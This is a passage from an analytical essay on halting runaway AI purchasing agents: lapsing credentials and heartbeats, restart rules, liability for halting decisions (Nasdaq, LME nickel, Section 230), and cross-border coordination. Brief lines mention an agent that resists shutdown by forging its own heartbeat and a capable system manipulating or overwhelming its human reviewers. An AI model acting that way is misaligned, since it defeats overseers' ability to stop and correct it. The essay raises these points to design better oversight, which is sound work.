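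A limit also has to suit each buyer. In September 2024 the SEC rejected the exchanges' proposal to narrow the price bands for about 2,000 thinly traded funds, according to the Federal Register. The exchanges had supported it with averages that mostly reflected a small number of heavily traded funds, and narrower bands might have interrupted legitimate price changes in the rest. If a marketplace based its limit on all orders together, the busiest buyers would dominate the figures in the same way, and the limit could be far too loose for a corner shop that buys twice a week.

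### Authority that lapses unless renewed

If an agent stops unless someone renews its permission, no one has to press a switch to stop it. The permission can be a credential that expires within minutes, after which sellers refuse the agent's orders. It can also be a heartbeat, a signal that arrives every few seconds, and the agent's program stops when the signal does. Or it can be a license that lasts for weeks or months.

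Before renewing an agent's credential, a server should compare the agent's recent orders with its limits. If the server renews the tomato agent's credential every five minutes unless someone objects, it will keep doing so all night. A heartbeat that shows only that a program is running has the same weakness, because the tomato agent never stopped running. Near Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, a train driver had a heart attack at the controls, and his weight probably held down a pedal that should have risen and braked the train. The train derailed, killing him and six passengers.

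The signal should also come from outside the agent, since one that resisted shutdown could otherwise send its own heartbeat and keep itself running.

Licenses work too slowly to stop a loop, but they suit gradual changes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest recertifying agents periodically as tests improve. A license could also end whenever the developer changes the underlying model. But it might expire while the certifier's office is closed for the holidays.

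These designs miss fewer halts but cause more false ones. An agent that renews its credential every five minutes does so about 105,000 times a year. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, the agent wrongly stops about ten times a year. At 100 euros each, these false halts cost about 1,000 euros a year, while a single ten-minute loop costs 120,000. But if each false halt costs 5,000 euros, the yearly total is over 50,000 euros, and letting credentials lapse saves money only if it prevents at least one such loop every two years or so.

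If the credential were valid for 15 minutes but still renewed every five, the agent could keep running through two failed renewals in a row. But the loop could also continue for up to ten more minutes after someone refused to renew the credential, and the change wouldn't help in a long outage at the issuer.

A credential can also expire halfway through a task, such as after the agent has bought tomatoes but before it has booked a truck to collect them. To prevent this, the wholesaler could set only the agent's authority to buy to expire, so that the agent could still cancel orders and arrange collection.

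### Conditions for restarting

Before the tomato agent restarts, its record of purchases should match the sellers' records, and its limits should be working. Someone should also find the cause of the loop, though that may take days. If the cause is still unknown, the agent could buy one lot, wait for the confirmation, and then buy no more than ten lots a night for a week.

Exchanges sometimes loosen their limits when trading resumes. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening a share, other exchanges may resume trading it after ten minutes, normally with price bands three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds. The wider bands allow for any change in the share's price during the pause. A restarted purchasing agent needs no such allowance, so its limits should start tight. The exchanges' fallback for technical faults is still worth copying, because otherwise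 a crash in a marketplace's checking system would leave every paused agent stuck.

Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to resume after a mistaken stop. If the marketplace paused the Christmas order after 20 lots, the agent should buy only the remaining 20 when it resumes.

### Dividing the work

The costs are a reason to let automatic rules impose stops that are short, narrow and reversible, and to leave other stops to people. Pausing one agent for two minutes by mistake costs little, but waiting two minutes for a person to approve the pause would cost the wholesaler 24,000 euros. Closing a marketplace for a day could cost far more, and canceling completed deals, as the London Metal Exchange did with nickel, is hard to undo.

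The broadest stop in American finance, the market-wide trading halt, is automatic. An automatic trigger suits it because everyone can see the index, and its fall is a fair measure of the problem the halt is meant to address. A fixed rule also prevents arguments and lobbying during a crash. An agent market has no comparable measure yet, so automatically shutting down the whole market would be much riskier.

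Narrow stops can also add up to a broad one, as they did on August 24. NYSE proposed a market-wide trigger based on the number of halted securities, but the exchanges left it out when they made the current rules permanent. A marketplace could use a count of paused agents to alert a person. If the marketplace paused 50 agents within a minute, someone should find out whether the agents share a fault or the trigger is wrong.

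Breeden doubts that firms can have a person check everything an agent does. In June, Coinbase's network handled about sixty agent payments a second. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, about 600 people would have to be on duty day and night. If automatic rules paused one payment in 10,000 and a person spent five minutes on each, two people on duty could do the work. Members of the Bank of England's consortium suggested predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses of AI.

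If a faulty update paused 1,000 agents at once, two reviewers would need more than 40 hours to check them one by one, so they would have to group the cases by cause. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

The rules must therefore specify what happens when nobody answers. The tomato agent can stay paused until morning, because a missed delivery costs less than another loop. An agent that pays wages might resume after a few minutes, but only for payments that match last month's payroll.

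## Liability for halting and for failing to halt

The people who write the rules for halting agents, or who respond to the alarms, will consider what each kind of error could cost them. A marketplace will hesitate to stop agents if it has to pay for every healthy one it stops, but it will stop anything that looks odd if it pays only for the dangerous ones it misses.

### How liability sets the threshold

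Suppose a holder pays F when it halts a healthy agent and M when it leaves a dangerous one running. If the chance that an agent is dangerous is p, halting it costs the holder (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it running costs p × M. Halting is cheaper when p is greater than F/(F + M).

If a false halt does 100 euros of harm and a missed halt does 900, the holder should halt the agent once the chance of danger passes 100/1,000, or 10%. A holder that pays those sums for its errors will choose that threshold. A holder that pays the same for either error will wait until the chance passes 50%. At 30%, it would leave the agent running, which does 270 euros of harm on average, when a halt would do only 70. A holder that pays nothing for false halts has a threshold of zero and will halt the agent on the slightest suspicion.

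The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two payments, so halving both leaves it at 10%. But a holder that pays for neither error has no threshold and will decide based on its other interests, such as the fee a marketplace earns on each order.

These differences matter in the earlier market of 100,000 agents, where 100 are dangerous and one holder's alarm goes off for 70% of dangerous agents and 2% of healthy ones. An agent that sets off the alarm has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. Stopping every such agent would prevent 63,000 euros of harm but cause almost 200,000 euros. A holder liable for both errors would wait for a second, independent alarm, which raises the chance to about 55%. A holder with immunity for false halts would stop every agent at its first alarm.

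### Why American exchanges have immunity

On December 5, 2003, shares in Corinthian Colleges fell from $57.45 to $38.97 in twelve minutes. One customer had mistakenly sent multiple sell orders to several trading venues, a cause similar to that of the tomato loop. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:58 and resumed it at 11:55. At about 12:30 it announced that it would cancel every trade made during the fall.

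DL Capital had bought shares as the price fell and sold them at a profit after trading resumed. Nasdaq canceled the purchase but not the sale, so DL Capital had sold shares it no longer owned and had to buy replacements at a loss. It sued Nasdaq for fraud, arguing that the exchange should have announced its plans sooner. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2005. Its opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *Dl Capital Grp., Llc v. Nasdaq Stock Mkt., Inc*, holds that the immunity is absolute, with no exception for fraud.

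The court reasoned that exchanges do regulatory work that the SEC would otherwise have to do, and that lawsuits from traders would hamper that work. Oversight by the SEC replaces these lawsuits: the agency approves or rejects an exchange's rules and can punish an exchange that breaks them, even by revoking its registration. This may deter bad decisions, but it doesn't compensate a trader like DL Capital.

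An exchange has no immunity when it acts as a private business. Steven Weissman bought 82,800 shares in the telecom company WorldCom for his children and lost almost all of the investment when the company collapsed. He sued Nasdaq over advertisements that had promoted WorldCom. In *Weissman v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit let the case proceed because advertising a share isn't regulation. Immunity depends on what the exchange did, regardless of its motive. Nafday notes that this ruling read the immunity more narrowly than two other federal appeals courts had.

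Facebook's first day of public trading, May 18, 2012, tested the limits of liability for a decision about halting. Nasdaq's software had to recalculate the opening price whenever someone canceled an order, but each recalculation could include only one cancellation, and new ones kept arriving. According to the Southern District of New York (2013), Nasdaq ended the repeated recalculations by switching to an untested backup system, which left more than 30,000 orders stuck. Its executives considered halting trading but decided against it.

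Investors claimed $500 million in damages from Nasdaq over the Facebook IPO, according to Insurance Journal's *Nasdaq Denied Immunity for Some Investors’ Claims Over Facebook IPO* (2013). The judge held that Nasdaq was immune from claims over its decision not to halt trading (Carrier Management, 2013). But the investors could sue over the design, testing and promotion of the software, which Steptoe's *Judge Sweet Dismisses Some But Not All Claims Against NASDAQ* describes as work done before trading began.

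That division would suit an agent marketplace too. Staff could decide quickly without fearing a lawsuit, but the marketplace would still have to pay if its switch didn't work. It would also need its own equivalent of the SEC.

### The London nickel trades

British courts have examined a much larger cancellation. On March 8, 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) canceled $12 billion of nickel trades, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024). The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) gives the fullest account of that morning.

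Nickel had risen 69% the day before, which the exchange's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, attributed to the war in Ukraine. Overnight the price doubled. At about 4:49 a.m. operations staff switched off the price bands, which reject orders at unusual prices until the trader confirms them, because the bands were rejecting genuine orders. Chamberlain woke at about 5:30 and within twenty minutes had concluded that no news could explain the overnight rise. The price peaked at $101,365 a tonne at 6:08.

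At 7:24 the LME's clearinghouse calculated that members would owe another $19.75 billion in margin by nine o'clock. It expected at least five of them to default. To close out their positions, it would have to buy nickel, which could push the price up further and cause more defaults. The exchange stopped trading at 8:15.

The LME then had to decide what to do with the trades already made. It could have let them stand and based margin on the previous day's price, but the clearinghouse would then have held too little collateral. Adjusting the prices would have imposed deals that nobody had agreed to. It was also unclear when the market had become disorderly, so the LME canceled every trade since midnight. It announced this at 12:05 and reopened the market eight days later. Investigators later found that traders who had bet on a lower price had been rushing to buy.

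Elliott, an American hedge fund, said the cancellation had cost it about $456 million in profits. Jane Street, a trading firm, put its loss at around $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. British law protects exchanges from damages claims over their regulatory work unless they act in bad faith or breach the Human Rights Act. The two firms therefore asked the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful and claimed damages for interference with their property.

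The High Court rejected both cases in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The appeal judges corrected the High Court on some points, holding that courts, not the exchange, decide whether a procedure was fair, and that Elliott's unfinished trades counted as property. But Elliott had acquired that property subject to the exchange's power to cancel trades in exceptional circumstances. In January 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, and three other groups of claimants then gave up their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*.

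Elliott complained that traders could no longer be certain of a trade before settlement (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). This uncertainty is harmful, as DL Capital's loss showed. Elliott's lawyers also objected that the LME had not released documents on its internal "Kill Switch" and "Trade Halt" procedures until May 2024, six months after the first ruling (Mining Weekly, *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*).

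The LME's incentives favored cancellation. It owed Elliott nothing for canceling, while its sister company, the clearinghouse, would have faced defaults if the trades had stood. The decision may still have been right, but these incentives are a good reason for courts to review such decisions. An ordinary shopping platform isn't a public authority, so a company whose agent it excluded could not ask for the same review.

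The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, did fine the LME £9.2 million in March 2025 for being unprepared. It was the regulator's first penalty against such an exchange. Only fairly junior staff had been on duty between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m., and their training covered only erroneous trades and rogue algorithms. They might have recognized the tomato loop, but when prices spiked, they switched off the price bands and didn't alert a senior manager.

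The fine was about a thousandth of the value of the canceled trades. Like Knight's $12 million penalty, it seems too small to change a holder's threshold much. The LME has since limited daily price moves to 15%, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

### Blocking in good faith on the internet

American online services have a narrower immunity. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects firms that supply others with tools for restricting such material, so a security company that blocks an agent for spreading malware could probably rely on it.

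A marketplace that refuses the tomato order probably could not, because the law covers restricting access to "material", such as posts or software, and the marketplace is declining a deal. Blocking a seller's agent that floods buyers with false offers fits the law's wording better, because people read those offers. A bank declining a payment fits least well.

Motive also matters here, unlike under exchange immunity. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the law doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. If Meta could show that Amazon had blocked Muse to protect its own shopping tools, Amazon would have trouble using this defense.

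### Does having a switch create a duty to use it?

Under American common law, a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger. The riders near Boston who walked past the escalator's stop button probably owed the trapped man nothing, but the transit authority that ran the escalator owed its passengers care. A duty can also arise when someone creates the danger, has a special relationship with the victim, or promises protection that others rely on. A marketplace that advertises protection against runaway agents therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that installs the same switch without advertising it.

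The principal comes closest to creating the danger, since it set the agent to work. If a wholesaler knows that its agent is overloading a grower's website and leaves it running, the grower has a plausible negligence claim. The wholesaler owes no such duty to itself, but it still has to pay for the tomatoes its agent buys.

A model developer may be liable for a defective product. A new EU product liability directive, which covers software, is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It makes producers liable, even without proof of carelessness, when a defect injures people or damages their private property. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses or losses to businesses, so neither the wholesaler nor a shopper with twelve pairs of running shoes could use it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

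Banks have the clearest duty to stop a payment. Under English law, a bank with reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is trying to defraud the customer must not pay until it has checked. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), but found no such duty when a customer personally orders a payment after being deceived. The judges had human agents in mind, and the tomato agent is mistaken rather than dishonest.

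A regulator is rarely liable for failing to act. American law, for example, bars damages claims over a federal agency's discretionary decisions, so Knight's shareholders could not have won damages from the SEC for not stepping in.

| Holder | When it might owe damages for a missed halt | What often limits its liability |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | It knows that its agent is harming someone else | The money it has |
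| Model developer | It promised protection, or a defect caused the harm | Contract caps; rules that exclude financial losses |
| Marketplace | It promised protection, or its own system caused the fault | Its terms of use; immunity, if it is a registered exchange |
| Payment provider | It had reason to suspect a dishonest agent, or ignored a customer's notice | Agreed security procedures; the customer's own consent |
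| Regulator | Rarely | Immunity for discretionary decisions |

### How contracts share out the loss

Where the law leaves gaps, contracts usually determine who is liable, and the party with more bargaining power writes them. Goodwin expects large merchants to shift the risk of disputed purchases to the company that runs the agent, while small merchants may have to bear it. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction and keep records. Following those rules protects a company from Visa's penalties, but not from a customer who claims that the agent exceeded its authority.

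Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability, which can also distort its threshold for halting. If a marketplace's terms limit any claim to 100 euros, it still pays the full 100 for a false halt but only 100 of the 900 euros lost from a missed one. Its threshold then rises from a 10% to a 50% probability that a halt is needed. Separate caps in proportion to the two harms would keep it at 10%.

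Contracts can also extend a marketplace's powers to people who never dealt with it. Elliott wasn't an LME member, but the exchange required its members to apply its rules to their clients, so its power to cancel trades applied to Elliott too. An agent marketplace could require the same of everyone in a delegation chain. The wholesaler's haulage contract would then specify what happens to the trucks when the marketplace cancels the tomato trade.

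### Who pays for an agent's mistake in 2026?

In the United States, consumers generally bear the loss from a mistaken bank account debit, while credit card charges are easier to dispute. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that card networks voluntarily go beyond the law by not holding cardholders liable for any unauthorized payments, and that merchants' fees fund this protection. It warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose newer payment systems that lack this protection. Klungness and colleagues note that regulators have not extended the federal rules on bank transfers to cryptocurrency payments.

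American Express went further in 2026 by offering to cover errors made by AI agents registered with it. Registration lets the company identify the agents whose errors it insures. Such cover also gives a card company a reason to stop a faulty agent early, since the company pays for the errors the agent makes if it isn't halted.

Britain has no specific rule on agents' errors. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might borrow from the rules on fraud in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The sender's payment provider must refund most victims, up to £85,000, and it splits the cost equally with the recipient's provider. Britain's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, might oblige a bank to accept payments from agents, or to restrict them when the risk is too high.

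A refund rule could produce many false halts. If a provider earns 0.80 euros on a 400-euro order and must bear half of any refund, blocking the order is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.4%. Freshfields adds that existing fraud systems treat a burst of payments as suspicious, although honest agents routinely produce such bursts.

EU law makes the provider refund payments that the customer did not authorize. But a shopper who gave the agent general permission to buy shoes may have authorized all twelve pairs. UK and EU rules also usually require two proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a phone, and Freshfields observes that none of these rules explicitly provides for an agent. Shoppers can also return most online purchases within 14 days, including the extra shoes. This right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or purchases by businesses, so the wholesaler can't use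 it to return its tomatoes.

### Immunity, strict liability or a compensation fund

Immunity suits decisions that nobody has time to study. Chamberlain had a few hours, and personal or corporate liability for $456 million is unlikely to have improved his judgment. But giving Amazon the same protection would let it exclude rivals without having to answer to anyone. A narrower immunity could cover short pauses made in good faith, provided the switch's holder gave reasons at once. The holder would remain liable for extending a pause without evidence, or for a switch that failed.

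Strict liability would make a holder pay for its errors however careful it had been. If it covered both false halts and missed halts in full, the holder would choose the right threshold without a court having to decide whether each halt was reasonable. In practice, harm from a missed halt is easier to prove, because it leaves the wholesaler with a bill for 120,000 euros. A false halt might cost ten growers a small sale each, and few of them would bother to claim. The holder would then pay too little for false halts and stop too many agents. A fixed payment to anyone whose agent it wrongly stopped would partly correct this.

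Strict liability is also harder to apply when there are several holders. If three holders split the 900 euros for a missed halt equally, but each pays the full 100 for a false halt of its own, each one's threshold for halting rises from 10% to 25%, and all three would tolerate too much danger. Making one holder liable first would avoid this. The principal should also bear part of the loss, or the wholesaler would have little reason to set a spending cap.

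A compensation fund would pay victims without waiting for a court to find fault. After the Facebook offering, the SEC let Nasdaq pay its members up to $62 million, although Nasdaq's rules had capped such payments at $500,000 a month. An outside regulator checked the claims. The plan covered only part of the losses and guaranteed nothing to ordinary investors who traded through those members.

The cost of a fund for agents would depend on how often holders make the same mistakes. In the earlier market of 100,000 agents, errors under the best voting rule cost about 4 euros per agent when holders erred independently and about 16 euros when their errors were correlated. But if a faulty update sent 1,000 agents into ten-minute loops on one night, the bill would reach 120 million euros. The fund would need a payout limit or a guarantor, much as a clearinghouse's default fund does.

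Equal contributions would also let a careless marketplace pay the same as a careful one. The fund could instead charge holders according to their records and recover money from any that ignored a clear alarm. The fund would work better as a supplement to liability than as a replacement for it.

A fund would also attract false claims. Goodwin expects some shoppers who merely regret a purchase to dispute the payment, and a wholesaler that had bought too many tomatoes could blame its agent. The fund would need the agent's instructions and logs to tell false claims from real ones, and it should leave enough of each loss uncovered that claimants have less reason to lie.

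## Markets that cross borders and have no central authority

Nobody in the foreign exchange market, where banks, funds and companies swap one currency for another, can make every holder pay into a compensation fund or make every venue stop trading, as a market-wide halt requires. Traders deal directly with banks or on competing platforms, in many countries and around the clock on weekdays, so no single exchange can shut them all out.

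Even a large platform handles only part of the trading. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) estimates that one such platform, run by Thomson Reuters, handled 5% to 10% of spot trading between sterling and the dollar. (In a spot trade, the two sides usually exchange currencies within two days.) A halt on that platform would leave at least 90% of the trading untouched. A government can give orders to banks on its own territory, but a fund in New York could still sell pounds to a bank in Singapore.

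### The sterling flash event of October 2016

At about 12:07 a.m. London time on October 7, 2016, sterling began to fall against the dollar. It lost roughly 9% in about 40 seconds and regained most of that within ten minutes.

The Markets Committee, a group of central bank officials that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found several causes of the event. Few people trade currencies at that hour, so a burst of selling moves the price further. According to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), some traders were selling pounds to hedge options, and the falling price set off stop-loss orders, which sell automatically at a preset level. Some of the staff on duty also knew less about which algorithms suited such conditions.

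An automatic pause in sterling futures trading at CME may have made the fall worse. Spot trading continued elsewhere, but Noss and colleagues explain that some banks probably use the futures price as a guide when they quote spot prices. Without it, those banks may have quoted worse prices or stopped quoting.

The evidence for this is indirect. The pound fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, within the 1.03% to 2.87% range that the Bank of England researchers' model predicts from the sell orders alone. The orders can't explain the much larger fall that followed. In *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) suggest this gap might support the idea that CME's pause amplified the move. But banks were also withdrawing for other reasons, and Noss and colleagues concede it is hard to know how much weight each explanation deserves.

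In May 2010, CME's five-second pause in trading seems to have steadied the contract it applied to. In 2016, the trouble was in a market that CME couldn't pause. A similar problem could arise if one agent marketplace halted while others kept trading. Sellers elsewhere who based their tomato prices on its listings would lose that reference while agents went on buying.

On November 28, 2025, a cooling failure at a data center stopped trading at CME for several hours and left traders without its prices. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME suffers multi-hour disruption* (2025) described traders as "flying blind", though some currency trading resumed on the EBS platform.

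### The yen in January 2019

On January 3, 2019, the yen rose 3% against the dollar in about 30 seconds, with no important news. US markets had closed, Tokyo had not opened, and Japanese banks were on holiday. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019), brokers were probably closing Japanese retail investors' losing bets automatically, which meant buying yen. Some algorithms that normally offer to buy and sell may have switched off because conditions were unusual. The gap between buying and selling prices widened from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen. The disturbance then spread to the Australian dollar, which fell 3% against the US dollar within about two minutes.

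Nobody halted or reopened the market. Traders told the Reserve Bank that the Australian dollar stopped falling when people at banks and investment institutions decided to buy it. The steadier price may then have brought the algorithms back.

### What takes the place of a halt

Each platform can set limits and cancel trades only on its own system. After the sterling crash, Thomson Reuters canceled an outlying trade and raised the official low on its platform from $1.1378 to $1.1491, as Fortune (2016) reported. Other dealers didn't have to accept that figure. The trade publication Risk.net reports in *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion* that a group of banks tried to settle on a low of $1.18, over 4% above the price of some actual trades. The choice affected customers because a stop-loss order at $1.15 would take effect if the low was $1.1491, but not if it was $1.18.

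A bank can also stop quoting prices, which acts as a private kill switch that protects the bank but harms the market. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) found that dealers' trading in sterling-dollar derivatives dropped from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. The gap between investment banks' buying and selling prices grew to 60 times its normal size. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders kept trading, and their share of the market rose from 35% to 98%, but they bought too little to stop sterling's fall. Growers' agents could leave a food market just as quickly. If they all shut down when they saw unusual demand, the tomato loop could leave genuine buyers with nobody to buy from.

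The EU's rules on kill switches don't fill this gap, because MiFID II doesn't cover spot currency trading. The industry relies instead on the FX Global Code, a voluntary set of principles that central banks and market participants published in 2017. Its drafters took lessons from the sterling crash, including that traders should consider how their trades might disrupt the market and that firms need to supervise their trading algorithms. They also considered how to determine the lowest price in a flash event. The Code didn't prevent the yen's jump. It gives nobody the power to halt trading, and it doesn't oblige banks to keep quoting prices.

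CLS, a settlement company owned by large banks, handles the final step of many currency trades. It pays out both currencies at the same time, so a bank can't hand over its pounds and never receive the dollars it is owed. If one side fails to pay, CLS returns the other side's money, but unlike a clearinghouse, it doesn't guarantee that the trade will go through. It couldn't have slowed either flash event, because spot trades normally settle two days later.

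### An agent in five countries

Suppose the food wholesaler is in Austria and rents a server in Singapore. It uses an American developer's model, a British marketplace and a Canadian payment provider. These borders matter little in the tomato loop, because an employee in Vienna can end the program in Singapore with one command.

Borders matter when the principal doesn't want to stop the agent. Suppose the Austrian firm also runs a selling agent that misleads Canadian shoppers about prices, and the firm is happy with the profits. A Canadian court can easily bind the payment provider. It may also be able to bind the American developer and the British marketplace if they do business in Canada, but it probably can't bind the cloud company in Singapore.

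A firm that has to obey the order also needs to know whether it must stop the agent everywhere or only in Canada. In *Google v. Equustek*, the Canadian company Equustek accused its distributor Datalink of selling counterfeit versions of its product. Datalink kept selling despite court orders, so a court ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order by seven votes to two on June 28, 2017 (Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, Canada*). The judges wrote that "The Internet has no borders" (quoted in Smart & Biggar, *Supreme Court of Canada states the Internet has no borders*). They reasoned that Google did business in British Columbia, and that a court with authority over a company can restrain what it does anywhere if the order would otherwise be ineffective.

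Google sued in California three weeks later, and Equustek didn't respond, according to IR Global's *Google v. Equustek*. In November 2017 the American court blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States, finding that the order undermined American law and threatened free speech. The British Columbia court kept its order anyway. It held that the American ruling prevented enforcement only in American courts and didn't limit the Canadian court's power over Google, according to MDWiki's *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*.

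The EU's highest court reached a narrower result in *Google v. CNIL* (2019), a dispute with the French data protection authority. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from results for their name, but the court declined to require Google to remove them worldwide. Perez contrasts the two cases, though they don't directly contradict each other, because the Canadian judges were deciding how far a court's power over a company reaches, while the European judges were deciding what a particular law requires. The European court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the interests involved.

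If the Canadian approach applied to the dishonest selling agent, the developer might have to stop serving it everywhere. Under the European approach, the developer would only have to protect customers in the territory concerned. A marketplace could limit its protection this way by refusing orders with a Canadian delivery address. The developer would find it harder, because the agent's requests come from Singapore regardless of the nationality of its owner or victims.

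A worldwide order is more likely to work, but it also spreads a country's mistakes to other countries. If any country could stop an agent everywhere, the strictest government would in effect decide for all the others. An order can have this effect without claiming worldwide reach, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026.

### The Conficker working group

The best example of people stopping a program across borders without any such order is the response to Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. It spread to millions of machines, which its author could potentially control together. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. The author could predict the list and needed to register only a few of them to send instructions.

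Security researchers worked out how to predict the list too, and began registering the addresses first. A small company, Support Intelligence, initially did much of this at its own expense. In February 2009 its allies met in Atlanta with Microsoft, the FBI and ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses. The operators of .com, .org and three other domains agreed to block the addresses, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010).

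The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 1, spread over about 110 domains, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to win cooperation in more than 100 countries. Some national operators refused to block anything without a court order. Even if the group had blocked 99.9% of the addresses, the author would have had 50 left each day. The new version also let infected computers pass files directly to one another, without using a web address.

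The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the working group largely kept the Conficker worm's creator from using the network of infected computers. But the creator still updated nearly a million of them, and millions remained infected. Members were also free to leave, and one told the reviewers that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything "because they'd quit". Perez cites this remark as a warning about relying on volunteers to stop AI agents.

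That weakness was tolerable because nearly everyone involved wanted to stop the worm. It would be more serious if the Austrian firm's marketplace and payment provider earned fees from its misleading sales, because either could then keep a profitable customer by leaving the group.

### Three ways to coordinate a halt

Governments could agree to recognize each other's halts, set up a shared system of emergency contacts, or give one international authority the power to stop agents.

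| Arrangement | Who can refuse to stop the agent | How far a mistaken halt spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | A country, on grounds agreed in advance | To every participating country |
| Shared emergency contacts | Any firm or authority that gets the message | Only to those who act on it |
| International authority | Nobody, except by winning an appeal | Everywhere |

EU countries already recognize some of each other's halts in securities trading. When one regulator suspends a share over suspected market abuse, the others must follow unless the suspension could seriously harm investors or orderly trading. The arrangement works partly because these countries share most of their rules. Among countries with fewer shared rules, unjustified halts would accumulate. If twenty countries each ordered one unjustified halt a year and recognized all the others', each would have twenty. They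 could reduce the harm by automatically recognizing only a short pause, after which each country would decide for itself.

Regulators may follow one another without a formal agreement, as they did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. In that case, they were all responding to the same two crashes. A faulty AI agent, by contrast, may leave evidence on several firms' servers, so regulators would need to share it before they could act together.

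Emergency contacts are the cheapest of the three to set up. Suppose a thief runs a copy of the wholesaler's agent that orders as fast as the loop did. If an employee has to phone five firms in turn, at ten minutes a call, the copy can place orders worth 600,000 euros before the last call ends. A single message to all five would let whoever reads it first stop the orders. The firms have to authenticate the message, since an impostor could have sent it. They should also confirm what they have stopped. Perez observes that the EU AI Act's notification duties don't require this confirmation.

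The Conficker group's experience supports a permanent system. Its members relied on personal contacts to alert the US government, and they later recommended an official warning channel and two or three paid staff to keep track of the work. But a contact list can't force anyone to act, and it helps little if the person contacted is asleep when the warning arrives.

An international authority could overrule a firm that refused, but it would need a working connection to every developer, marketplace and payment provider, and a way to check that each had obeyed. Perez argues that putting all these powers in one body would concentrate the coordination problem there. It would also concentrate the damage from a false or politically motivated halt. Even ICANN could only ask national operators to block Conficker's addresses. Governments seem unlikely to give a new body more power over their banks and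 AI companies than they have given ICANN over web addresses.

### The Financial Stability Board and the G7 in 2026

International work on AI in finance has so far been mainly advice and information sharing. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries, can make recommendations but can't bind its members. In May 2026 it was preparing for a briefing on weaknesses in the financial system that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. On June 10 the FSB opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

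A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks further with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber experts group to share more information and identify best practices. Breeden cited both initiatives and urged authorities not to "wait for a crisis to build the cooperation we need".

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and runs the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting on August 31. He warned that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and undermine confidence across markets (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) reports that he called safe model release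 "on a global basis" a priority and added that "AI will not respect national borders". He also wanted financial firms to be able to recover quickly from disruption and to make sure their critical suppliers could too, according to the FSB (2026).

Bailey's priorities would reduce the chance of a dangerous model reaching the market and help banks survive attacks, but they don't establish who would stop an agent that is already trading in five countries. The G7's cyber experts could start with a list of emergency contacts who can be reached at any hour, as long as it included the private firms that hold the kill switches.
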